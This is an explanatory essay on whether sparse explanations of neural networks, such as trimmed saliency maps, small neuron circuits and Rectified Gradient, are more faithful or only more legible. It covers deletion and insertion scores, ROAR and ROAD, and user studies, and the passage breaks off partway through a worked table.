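# Does making an explanation sparse make it more faithful, or only easier to read?

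## What a sparse explanation is and what makes one faithful

A sparse explanation of a neural network names a small share of the pixels, neurons, features or weights behind an output. A large network performs billions of multiplications to produce one answer, which is far more than anyone can read, but most people can read a list of ten items. That list is faithful only if it describes what the network did. The way to test this is to change something in the network or its input and check whether the explanation predicted the result.

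### Units, gradients and ablation

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through successive layers of simple arithmetic. The basic unit of each layer is a neuron, which multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a fixed function, often one that turns negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Researchers also treat larger pieces as units, such as a channel, which is a group of neurons that apply the same filter at every position in an image. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody decides what any one neuron should stand for, so a trained network comes with no description of how it works.

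The gradient of an output with respect to a unit is the rate at which the output changes when the unit's activation changes slightly. Multiplying the activation by the gradient gives a first-order estimate of how much the output would fall if the unit were set to zero. With an activation of 2 and a gradient of 3, the estimate is 6. The estimate is exact when the output changes linearly with the activation, but can be far off otherwise.

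An attribution is a number of this kind, given to each pixel or unit and meant to measure how much it contributed. A saliency map shows the attributions of all the pixels as an image. There are dozens of ways to compute attributions, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that none is free of assumptions. Many methods need a baseline, such as an all-black image, to stand for "nothing there". Some satisfy completeness, meaning that the attributions add up to the output minus the output at the baseline. The attributions depend on which method is chosen. The survey cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Two methods can therefore pick different top ten pixels, and whether the model used either set is a separate question.

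Ablation measures a unit's effect by experiment instead of estimating it. The researcher overwrites the unit's activation with zero (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation), lets the rest of the network run as usual, and records what changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call mean ablation slightly more principled because an activation of zero has no special meaning. They generally prefer to paste in the unit's activation from a different, carefully chosen input, which tends to keep the network closer to states that occur in normal use.

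### Faithful and legible

An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model computed, so that it predicts the effect of interventions on the model. It is legible if a person can read and summarise it easily, whether or not it is faithful.

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates faithfulness from plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and treats readability as a further quality. It uses an invented example to show that an explanation can help users without being faithful. A text classifier comes with a heat map that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better with the map than without it, because highlighted punctuation looks odd and warns them of an error, yet the highlighted words and marks had nothing to do with any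 decision. Conversely, a printout of every weight and activation is a perfectly accurate account of what a network computed, but no one can read it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argued that faithfulness should be graded rather than treated as a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model and loses information, so there will always be some input on which it fails. Sparse explanations need a graded standard more than most explanations do, because they leave information out on purpose.

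In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) propose conditions that can be checked numerically. The attribution must predict, to within a stated tolerance, the change in output that an intervention causes. Training must also have prepared the model for that intervention; otherwise the result may only show how the model handles unfamiliar inputs. A separate condition, coverage, requires the named variables to account for at least a stated fraction of the prediction, with the remainder reported. The team works at Guide Labs, which trains language models to meet these conditions, so it has an interest in finding fault with older methods. The conditions are still useful, and coverage is the one a short list is most likely to fail.

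### Four things that can be sparse

Researchers apply the word "sparse" to four different objects, and a result about one of them does not automatically carry over to the rest.

An explanation can be sparse because someone hides every pixel below a threshold in the displayed map, or because they name only a few units, say twenty neurons out of several thousand, as responsible for a behaviour. Neither step changes the model, so anyone can still test on the original network whether the remaining pixels or neurons matter.

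A network's weights are sparse when most of them are zero, either because someone permanently deleted them (network pruning) or because the network was trained that way. Both methods produce a different model, so an explanation may describe a pruned network very well and still be wrong about the original.

Last, the basis can be sparse. A basis is the set of directions used to describe a layer's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rebuilds these activations from a few entries in a large learned dictionary, and the explanation then refers to those entries, or latents, instead of neurons. The rebuilt activations only approximate the real ones. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that many different sparse dictionaries can fit the same activations about equally well, so a good fit does not show that the entries are the variables the model uses.

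There is direct evidence that one kind of sparsity need not bring another. Chalasani, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training*, showed that in one-layer networks sparse weights lead directly to sparse attributions. In deeper image classifiers the link weakened. A training penalty that favours small weights made the saliency maps much less sparse than adversarial training did, at comparable accuracy. (Adversarial training shows the network inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause mistakes.)

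To compare maps, Chalasani and colleagues used the Gini index, which economists know as a measure of inequality. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, had tested fifteen measures against six criteria, and only the Gini index met them all. Take the absolute values of the N attributions and sort them from the smallest, c₍₁₎, to the largest, c₍N₎. With ‖c‖₁ for their sum, the index is

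$$G = 1 - 2\sum_{k=1}^{N} \frac{c_{(k)}}{\lVert c \rVert_1}\left(\frac{N-k+\tfrac{1}{2}}{N}\right)$$

For a map of four pixels with all the attribution on one of them, only the last term is nonzero, and G = 1 − 2 × (0.5/4) = 0.75. If the four pixels share the attribution equally, G = 0. If two pixels share it equally and the other two have none, G = 0.5. The maximum for N pixels is 1 − 1/N, which is 0.75 for four pixels and very close to 1 for a full-sized photograph.

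The Gini index measures how concentrated a map is and does not depend on position, so a concentrated map can still put its attribution in the wrong place. If all the attribution moved from the pixel that decided the output to one that had no effect, G would still be 0.75.

### Two worked examples

Suppose an output of 30 is a plain sum. One unit adds 10, and a thousand other units add 0.02 each, or 20 in total. The explanation that is easiest to read includes only the large unit. That unit contributes five hundred times as much as any other, so any sensible ranking puts it first, but it accounts for only a third of the output.

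The explanation is right about the unit it names, since ablating that unit takes the output from 30 to 20, as an attribution of 10 predicts, but it is wrong about everything else. A reader who takes it as complete expects ablating the named unit to reduce the output to 0, and expects no change from ablating the other thousand units, which in fact reduces the output to 10. A slightly longer list does not help much, because covering half the output takes 251 units and covering 90% takes 851. The full, correct list of contributions scores about 0.33 on the Gini index. Setting the thousand small entries to zero raises the score to 0.999, even though it only deletes true information.

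A set of units is sufficient for a behaviour if keeping only that set preserves the behaviour, and necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. In the second example, the output is the larger of two inputs, and both inputs equal 5. If we keep the left input and set the right one to zero, the output is still 5, so the left input is sufficient. If we set the left input to zero instead, the output is also 5, so the left input is not necessary. The same is true of the right input. An explanation that names only one input therefore passes a sufficiency test but fails a necessity test, and it is no better supported than an explanation that names only the other.

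Naming both inputs is an improvement, but the list doesn't show how they combine. The same list would fit an output equal to the smaller input, where the results are reversed. Removing either input then gives 0, so each is necessary and neither is sufficient.

Gradients can also misestimate an input's effect here. If the right input is changed to 4.9, the output follows the left input alone, so activation times gradient assigns 5 to the left and 0 to the right. But removing the left input lowers the output by only 0.1.

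Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same structure as an OR gate. A search that breaks one component at a time misses both branches, while a search that restores one component at a time in a broken run finds them. In language models, they give the example of backup heads, which do little until someone ablates another unit and then take over part of its work. One study they cite measured the compensation at about 70%, so ablation shows only about 30% of the original unit's effect.

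*Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports results for whole circuits, which are small sets of connected units said to carry out one behaviour. For each of 16 story prompts, the researchers searched for the neurons behind the predicted next word. With twenty neurons, 14 of the 16 circuits scored at least 0.95 on reproducing the model's prediction. Removing those neurons cut the word's probability at least fivefold in only 11 of the 16, so at least three circuits did well on the first test but not the second. For some prompts much of the probability remained, which suggests that other neurons also supported the word. Joshi and colleagues count it among the field's common overstatements to call a set of units the mechanism for a behaviour when an experiment shows only that those units can change it.

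### Whether there is a short explanation to find

The argument for sparsity is that a network may use few of its features at a time, in which case a short list could be nearly complete and the discarded items would be mostly noise. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) supports this for image classifiers. At every layer, contributions to the output were concentrated in a smaller share of the channels than activations were, and they became more concentrated with depth. Many channels are active on a given image but matter little to the decision. The study also found that contributions varied along more independent directions than activations did, so a short list that explains one image may not explain the next one well.

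How sparse a computation looks also depends on what one counts. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) examined a three-layer network with over a billion paths, each a chain of connections from input to output. Half of the change in output came from fewer than 0.1% of the paths, about 1% of the connections, or close to 10% of the neurons in a layer. Paths give the smallest percentage, but 0.1% of a billion paths is still a million, far more than a tenth of a layer's neurons. The paper presents this concentration as a strength, but the figures account for only half of the output change.

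One argument against sparsity is that many networks may resemble the first worked example, which has a few large contributions and a long tail of small ones that matter in total. Ordinary training rewards correct predictions, and Madsen and colleagues stress that it does not reward a computation for dividing into a few meaningful parts. A short explanation of a network with such a long tail will be incomplete however well someone chooses its items.

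### What people do with short explanations

Experiments with users mainly test how easy explanations are to read, and shorter ones are not always easier. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), longer sets of rules took people more time and left them less satisfied, but had little effect on accuracy. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, found that the kind of complexity mattered, with newly defined concepts affecting performance more than repeated terms did. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found a clearer disadvantage to length. Their 125 participants had to find an explanation's concepts in a photograph, and recognised 71.7% of them when there were 8 but 56.8% when there were 32. Most participants wanted no more than 32 concepts,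 while some existing methods use hundreds.

The largest experiments, with 3,800 participants, are in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018). Participants estimated New York apartment prices with help from a linear model that used two or eight features. Only some of them saw its coefficients. The two-feature and eight-feature models made nearly the same predictions. A linear model's coefficients are the whole model, so showing them was fully faithful in both cases, and only the length differed. People who saw the two-feature model's coefficients were best at guessing its predictions. However, they followed those predictions no more closely than people who used the eight-feature model without seeing its coefficients, although following the model would have made them more accurate. When the model badly overpriced a one-bedroom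 apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw either model's coefficients corrected the error less than people who saw none. A note flagging the apartment as unusual nearly removed this gap, so information overload is the likely cause.

Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, asked 796 people to pick the more accurate of two pricing models from explanations that listed between 1 and 19 features. They found no evidence that the number of features mattered. People chose correctly 54.8% of the time when shown random importance scores, included as a placebo, and 50.9% of the time when shown the true coefficients of one of the simple linear models. A short list may therefore help someone imitate a model's predictions without helping them judge how accurate the model is.

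*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) varied the correctness of an explanation while keeping its appearance fixed. Two hundred people predicted how a simulated classifier would label a curve, guided by a highlighted region that overlapped the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Their mean accuracy was 69%, 62.5%, 54% and 52.5% respectively, compared with 50% for guessing, though the difference between the top two levels was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlights, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern that decided the label, and some who predicted well described the wrong one. People's ratings of the explanations correlated with their prediction accuracy only when the highlights were fully correct.

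## What deletion and insertion scores reward

People's ratings are a poor guide to whether an explanation is correct, so researchers also test explanations on the model itself. For image classifiers, the usual test removes pixels in the order a saliency map ranks them and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. This test bears directly on faithfulness because it changes the model's input. But the result depends only on the order of the pixels, so it is a poor way to find out whether a sparser map is more faithful.

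### How researchers compute the scores

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) proposed the deletion and insertion scores as an alternative to comparing maps with boxes that people had drawn around objects. A classifier may recognise a car partly by the road under it, and a map that correctly highlights the road does badly when compared with a box around the car.

To compute a deletion score, the researcher feeds the model the full image and records the probability it gives to the predicted class. The researcher then sets pixels to zero in rank order, highest first, a fixed number at a time, and records the probability after each step until the image is blank. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low area is good because it means that removing the top-ranked pixels eliminated most of the model's confidence.

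Insertion instead starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels in the same order, and a larger area under the curve is better. Petsiuk and colleagues chose a blurred start because adding pixels to a plain canvas can create false evidence. For example, a classifier may mistake an oval patch on a grey background for a balloon. They kept the constant fill for deletion because a good classifier can often infer what is in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

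The paper that introduced the deletion and insertion scores also introduced a mapping method, RISE. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion with a standard classifier. Grad-CAM, a popular method that uses gradients, scored 0.123 and 0.677. RISE builds a map by hiding random parts of the image thousands of times and recording the model's confidence. This is close to what the two scores measure, so we would expect RISE to have some advantage.

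For text, the matching measures are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Let f(x) be the probability of the predicted class for a text x of L words. Write x₋ₗ for the text without its l top-ranked words, and x₊ₗ for those l words alone. In the form used by Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, the measures are

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(x_{-l})\right]$$

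$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\left[f(x)-f(x_{+l})\right]$$

Comprehensiveness measures how much the model's confidence drops when the top words are removed, so a high score is good. Sufficiency measures how much confidence drops when only the top words are kept, so a low score is good, despite the name. The two scores are graded versions of the tests for whether a set of words is necessary and whether it is sufficient.

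### Why trimming a map leaves its score alone

Suppose a model's confidence is the sum of contributions from four pixels (0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1), and a removed pixel contributes nothing. An attribution map with exactly these values produces the following curves.

| Pixels removed or added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in deletion | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Confidence in insertion | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.0 |

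With straight lines between the points, the deletion area is

$$\tfrac{1}{4}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 1.0 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0\right) = 0.325$$

and no other order gives a lower one. The insertion area is 0.675. If the pixels were words, comprehensiveness would be 0.64 and sufficiency 0.36.

Cutting the map to its top two pixels leaves attributions of 0.5, 0.3, 0 and 0. The last two pixels are now tied, but their order does not matter because each contributes 0.1. The deletion area is still 0.325, and the other three scores do not change either. The map's Gini index rises from 0.35 to 0.56, so the map is sparser. It is also less accurate, because it implies that removing either of the last two pixels has no effect, when removing either one lowers the confidence by 0.1.

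The long-tailed sum from the previous section is a more extreme case. A map that includes only the sum's one large unit leaves out two thirds of the output, yet it gets the best possible deletion area, about 0.33 of the full output. This is because the thousand small units are tied, so deleting them in any order gives the same curve.

Zhou and Shah call a measure value-agnostic if it gives the same score to any two explanations that rank the features in the same order. They proved that comprehensiveness and sufficiency are value-agnostic, since both use the explanation only to order the words. Deletion and insertion are value-agnostic for the same reason.

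Cutting off the low values of a finished map creates ties but never reverses the order of two pixels. The score cannot change if the software breaks those ties in the original order, but it may rise or fall if the software breaks them at random. Cutting the four-pixel map to its top pixel leaves the other three tied, and the area is then 0.325, 0.375 or 0.425, depending on when the 0.3 pixel is deleted. If the original map had ranked that pixel last, random tie-breaking would improve the area from 0.425 to 0.375 on average, but only because the original order of those three pixels was worse than a random one.

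Trimming can still help. Suppose the true contributions are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, and a slightly noisy map gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0. Setting the 0.1 to zero brings the map closer to the truth, but the deletion area stays at 0.25. Only a measure that uses the attribution values can detect the difference. Infidelity, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) discuss in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, is one such measure. It is the average squared difference, over random changes to the input, between the output change the attributions predict and the actual change. If each trial removes one pixel at random, trimming lowers the noisy map's infidelity from 0.005 to 0.0025. In the first four-pixel example, trimming raises infidelity from 0 to 0.005.

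A method that computes a sparser map from the start can change the ranking, and therefore the scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion tends to favour sharper maps, while insertion tends to favour more spread-out ones, which add more of the secondary evidence early. The paper argues that deletion is preferable because its first steps stay close to the real image, while insertion starts far from it. The paper's own method scores best on deletion, and RISE scores best on insertion.

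The area also depends on the model. When contributions are positive and simply add up to 1, the lowest possible deletion area is (1 − G)/2, where G is the Gini index of the true contributions. For the four pixels, that is (1 − 0.35)/2 = 0.325. A model that relies on fewer pixels can therefore get a lower area even if the explanation method is no better, and a model whose confidence collapses more easily also gets a lower area. Both effects complicate comparisons between pruned and unpruned classifiers.

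### High scores without a faithful explanation

If only the order counts, one can search for the order that scores best. A 19-word sentence has too many orders to try them all, but both text measures are sums over list lengths, so a partial list has a partial score. Zhou and Shah used a beam search, which tries every word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial lists, tries every remaining word in second place, and continues until each word has a rank.

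On a classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive, the search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. The best of five standard methods, LIME, scored 0.682 and 0.033, and a random order scored 0.218 and 0.212. LIME fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the text. Even a search that kept a single partial list beat LIME, in less than a tenth of the time. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) had found something similar in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. When they gave each method the same computing budget on six text datasets, only their own local search, which optimised the score directly, consistently beat random search.

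Zhou and Shah see this as a reason to use the search. They looked for signs that it exploited quirks of the score and found few. Its rankings did well on most related measures, and still led on comprehensiveness when the researchers added noise to the order. They also took texts with random labels, planted words that gave the labels away, and trained classifiers on them, so they knew which words the classifiers had to be using.

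The results of that test were mixed. When the planted text was a single word, the search and LIME always ranked it first. When it was a whole sentence, planted under both labels, the search placed 67% of the planted words at the top, compared with 72% for LIME and 70% for a plain gradient method that had the worst comprehensiveness of the five. When only one label had planted sentences, the search did best, with 92%. Zhou and Shah attribute the difference to how closely each set-up matches the way the scores work. Deleting a planted sentence makes a text resemble the other label's texts if those have no planted sentences, but it can't supply the other label's sentence if they do.

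They add that every explanation method is the best one under at least one measure, distance from its own output. Coming first on a score is therefore weak evidence that a method is good until someone has argued that the score measures the right thing. The search also only ranks words, without estimating how much each one matters, so even a perfect ranking could not predict how large an effect an intervention would have.

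*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) gives a cruder demonstration. Class activation maps, such as Grad-CAM, highlight regions of an image using a weighted sum of a late layer's channels. The team built a deliberately useless one, Fake-CAM, which gives every pixel the same value except for the top-left corner, which gets zero. They scored it on two measures that *Grad-CAM++* (2017) had used. Average Drop is the average percentage fall in the model's confidence when the image is multiplied by the map, so a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as 50%. Average Increase is the share of images for which confidence rises instead.

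Fake-CAM leaves the image almost untouched, so it does extremely well on Average Drop and Average Increase. On VGG-16, an older image classifier, its Average Drop was 0.15%, against 26.13% for the best genuine method, and its Average Increase was 45.5%, against 24.8%. It did much worse on deletion, where lower is better, scoring 32.9 out of 100 when the genuine methods scored between 8.8 and 11.6. Insertion was less reliable. On VGG-16, Fake-CAM scored 35.7 and Grad-CAM, a standard method, only 19.6, even though nearly all of Fake-CAM's pixels are tied and their order is therefore more or less arbitrary. Grad-CAM scored higher on the five other networks.

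Unlike deletion, Average Drop depends on the map's values, but it favours maps that hide as little as possible. Poppi and colleagues responded with a combined score that also penalises complexity, meaning the total of the map's values, and Fake-CAM fell to 0.01 out of 100. Because the combined score rewards low totals by design, it cannot provide independent evidence that maps with low totals are more faithful.

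### Inputs unlike the training data

These tests usually violate Madsen and colleagues' condition that a model's training should prepare it for the intervention. Few models are trained on photographs with blacked-out patches or sentences with most of the words missing.

Hase and colleagues give the example of a language model trained to classify single words as positive or negative, whose classifications are explained by replacing the word with a special blank token. Every explanation depends on the model's output for the blank. Because the training data never contained the blank, that output comes largely from the model's starting weights and training settings. The explanations therefore partly reflect a random seed, although people expect them to reflect what the model learned.

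Their solution is to add a second copy of each text during training, with most of its words removed at random and the label unchanged. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over the six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. The step is sensible for anyone about to train a model, but less useful for a finished one, because further training would change the model being tested.

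How image patches are removed can matter more than which saliency map is tested. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested saliency maps on a breast MRI classifier and removed patches in four ways. Three painted over the patch with black, white, or the darkest value in the scan. The fourth, attention masking, excluded the patch from the network's computation.

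With black fill, a random order got a deletion area of 0.355 and the real methods got between 0.346 and 0.358, so the test hardly separated any of them from chance. With attention masking, the random order got 0.512 and the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, both got 0.336. Those two also swapped places depending on the fill, but their confidence intervals overlap, so the swap is weak evidence. The weak separation from chance under black fill is more worrying, because black fill is so common. The classifier was right on only 57% of the 116 test scans, and a stronger one may or may not give the same ranking.

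The study also measured the area over just the first 30% of patches, which is closer to what a reader of a short explanation needs. Gradient Attention Rollout led slightly there, 0.110 to 0.117, although the two methods were level over the full curve.

### What ROAR and ROAD repair

ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", retrains the network so that images with pixels removed are no longer unfamiliar to it. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replace the top-ranked share of pixels in every training and test image with the mean colour. They then train a new network from scratch on these images, five times for each setting, and measure its accuracy. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better map.

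In one experiment, removing 90% of the pixels at random from ImageNet photographs cut a network's accuracy from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the images being unfamiliar to the network, not from lost information.

The same thing happened on an artificial dataset in which only four of each example's 16 numbers were informative. The team tested the worst possible ranking, which put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly as numbers were removed in ranked order, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held until 75% of the numbers were gone and only the four informative ones remained.

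On real photographs, three well-known methods (plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation) did no better than a random ranking. Two methods that combine many noisy copies of a map did much better. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) later found that Rectified Gradient, a stricter version of Guided Backpropagation, got ROAR results similar to the original's.

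Because ROAR retrains the model, it no longer tests the one that the map explains, a limit that Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. For example, a classifier might recognise cows by the grass around them, and a faithful map would highlight the grass. If a researcher removes the grass from every image and retrains, the new network can learn to recognise the cows themselves. Its accuracy then barely falls, and the faithful map gets a poor score. Redundant evidence causes a similar problem, since accuracy may not drop until the researcher has removed every copy.

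In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) found a further flaw. The shape of the removed region can itself reveal the class. If the task is to say whether an object is on the left or the right, pixels removed according to a good map will be on the correct side, and the retrained network can infer the answer from the position of the hole. A network trained only on the black-and-white masks from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full images.

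They described the leak with mutual information, written I(a; b), which measures how much knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. For an altered image x′, a class C and a mask M,

$$I(x';C) = I(x';C \mid M) + I(M;C) - I(M;C \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure. The second is the class information in the mask's shape. The last term can cancel the second, but it is zero when the altered image reveals the mask, as an image with uniform grey holes does.

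Their alternative, ROAD ("remove and debias"), hides which pixels were removed. It replaces each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four directly adjacent pixels each get a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where removed pixels touch, it solves for their values together. The altered images then look natural enough that retraining hardly affects the ranking of methods. ROAD therefore skips retraining and tests the original model, which takes under 1% of ROAR's computing time.

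Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods by removing the most important pixels first, then checked whether the ranking stayed the same when they removed the least important first. With a fixed fill, the correlation between the two rankings was about zero. A smoothed version of Integrated Gradients ranked above three related methods in one removal order and below them in the other. With the new fill, the correlation rose to about 0.6. The team suggests that part of the remaining disagreement may be legitimate, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones.

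A map's ROAR and ROAD scores can both improve because of changes that have nothing to do with the model. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) blurred finished maps. Blurring uses only the map, so by the data processing inequality it cannot add information about the model. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78.

The likely reason is the shape of the removed region. On photographs of birds, a retrained network was 71% accurate when half the pixels were removed at scattered random positions, but 28% accurate when one random rectangle of the same area was removed. Neither choice depends on the model, but a solid block hides whole parts of a bird, while scattered gaps leave enough visible to recognise it. Blurring makes a map more block-like, so a sparse map of scattered pixels starts at a disadvantage.

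Trimming a finished map uses only the map, so it cannot add information about the model. ROAR and ROAD turn the map into a ranking before they remove anything, so they have the same limitation as deletion. Any change in their scores after trimming comes from how the software handles ties.

### What the scores can support

Two reasonable scores can also rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In the earlier example, the output equals the larger of two inputs. Suppose both are 0.5 and the model adds a third input of 0.2 to the larger one, giving a confidence of 0.7. Explanation A names one of the two equal inputs, and explanation B names the third. Keeping only A's input lowers the confidence by 0.2, while keeping only B's lowers it by 0.5, so A scores better on sufficiency. Removing A's input changes nothing, while removing B's lowers the confidence by 0.2, so B scores better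 on comprehensiveness.

Shanklin and colleagues show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can all contradict one another in this way. They argue that the measurements are less at fault than the explanations, whose meaning is left unspecified. A highlighted set of words may mean that the prediction depends on those words, or that those words are enough to support it. A list of attributions may be a set of numerical predictions, a ranking, or just a way to pick the top few. Each score tests one of these interpretations, and whoever uses the explanation has to justify the choice.

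That is also the best defence of deletion and insertion. A deletion curve shows that removing certain pixels, in a certain order and with a certain fill, lowers a particular model's confidence by a measured amount. Despite their criticism, Hase and colleagues accept that the cause of the drop is unambiguous for a single trained model, because the researcher changed the input and the output changed. The claim becomes doubtful when extended to other fills or to the sizes of the attributions.

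The most useful scores for a short explanation are those at its own length. In the four-pixel example, keeping the top two pixels preserves 0.8 of the confidence, and removing them leaves 0.2. These scores measure what the two-pixel list covers and what it omits, while the area of 0.325 averages over lists of every length.

The choice of claim has practical consequences for short lists. American lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers that divides the score among factors and reports the largest shares. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit together add 4 points to the risk score, but neither adds anything without the other. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors,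 so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either of the unlisted factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either of the listed ones. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case, but it would give no weight to two bad factors when either is enough to trigger the same penalty.

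## Saliency maps that keep only high-gradient units

Dropping units inside the network while computing a saliency map changes the pixels' values and therefore their order, so it might add information about the model that trimming a finished map cannot. Rectified Gradient does this by keeping, in every layer, only the units with the largest product of activation and gradient. Its maps are much cleaner than ordinary gradient maps, but whether they are also more faithful depends partly on what the noise in the ordinary maps was.

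### Where the noise comes from

The simplest saliency map gives each pixel the gradient of a class's score with respect to that pixel. On photographs, the map often looks grainy, with high values scattered over the background as well as the object. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) considered several possible reasons for this in *SmoothGrad*. The map may be accurate, because the network does rely on scattered pixels. Another possible reason is saturation, which can give important pixels a low gradient. For example, if an output is the smaller of x and 1, and x is 3, the gradient is zero even though setting x to zero would remove the whole output.

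Their own conjecture was that gradients fluctuate over tiny distances. They followed one pixel's gradient along a short path between two images that look identical to people and that the network classified correctly throughout, and the gradient still changed a great deal. Their remedy, also called SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the gradient maps M:

$$\hat{M}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}M(x+\varepsilon_k),\qquad \varepsilon_k\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

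They saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knows what the correct saliency map for a photograph looks like.

In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (2019), Kim, Seo and colleagues, who developed Rectified Gradient, attributed the noise to irrelevant features. Most image classifiers use the ReLU, a function that turns a neuron's negative sums into zero. An irrelevant feature with a positive value passes through, and so does its gradient. To show that gradient maps can be misleading, the team put the same 10 × 10 patch of random pixels in the top left corner of every CIFAR-10 training image and trained a network on the result. The patch could not help with the task, and accuracy barely changed (73.1%, against 74.6% without it), but gradient maps still highlighted the patch.

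This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the experiment shows that the patch carried no information about the label, but not that the network ignored it. The patch never varied during training, so the network had no reason to become insensitive to changes in it, and a gradient measures sensitivity to change. By definition, the gradient correctly predicts the effect of a small enough change to the patch. The noisy map is therefore accurate about small changes, but it may be a poor guide to what contributed to the decision.

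A second experiment addresses that question more directly. The team outlined the objects in 100 photographs and blocked activations at intermediate layers, either on the object or in the background. Blocking activations on the object reduced the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class more than blocking those in the background did. Yet both kinds of feature seemed to pass through the network's channels about equally often, although the team judged this only by looking at the activations. These results are a reason to filter units layer by layer, but they don't show that the background was irrelevant.

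### How Rectified Gradient selects units

To compute a gradient, software starts at the output and works back towards the pixels. Write a for a unit's activation and R for the gradient that has arrived at it from the layers above. An ordinary backward pass lets R through if the unit was active:

$$R_i^{(l)}=\mathbf{1}\left[a_i^{(l)}>0\right]R_i^{(l+1)}$$

Here **1**[...] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Rectified Gradient replaces the condition with a stricter one:

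$$R_i^{(l)}=\mathbf{1}\left[a_i^{(l)}R_i^{(l+1)}>\tau\right]R_i^{(l+1)}$$

At the input, it multiplies what is left of the gradient by the pixel values and sets negative results to zero.

The threshold τ is the qth percentile of the products in each layer, so some gradient always gets through. In most of the image experiments q was 98, so only the top 2% of units in a layer passed anything on. If τ is set to zero instead, a unit passes its gradient on only if the product is positive. Activations after a ReLU are never negative, so the unit must be active and its gradient positive. Guided Backpropagation applies the same rule by discarding negative gradients at every ReLU. Rectified Gradient with τ = 0 is therefore Guided Backpropagation multiplied by the input, with negative values removed at the end.

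A percentile of zero sets τ to the lowest product in the layer, which lets nearly everything through. Kim and colleagues found the resulting maps incomprehensible. Between the 20th and 80th percentiles, the maps hardly changed, because most activations are zero and τ stays near zero. Between the 80th and 90th, the maps of a butterfly also showed the flowers and grass around it, and above the 95th they showed mainly the spots on its wings. The user can choose almost any degree of sparsity, but the method doesn't indicate which degree matches the network.

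Kim and colleagues justify using the product with a small linear example. The output is a₁ + 10a₂ − 100a₃ + 1000a₄ plus a constant, the activations are (3, 2, 1, 0), and only one unit may pass.

| Unit | Activation | Gradient | Activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
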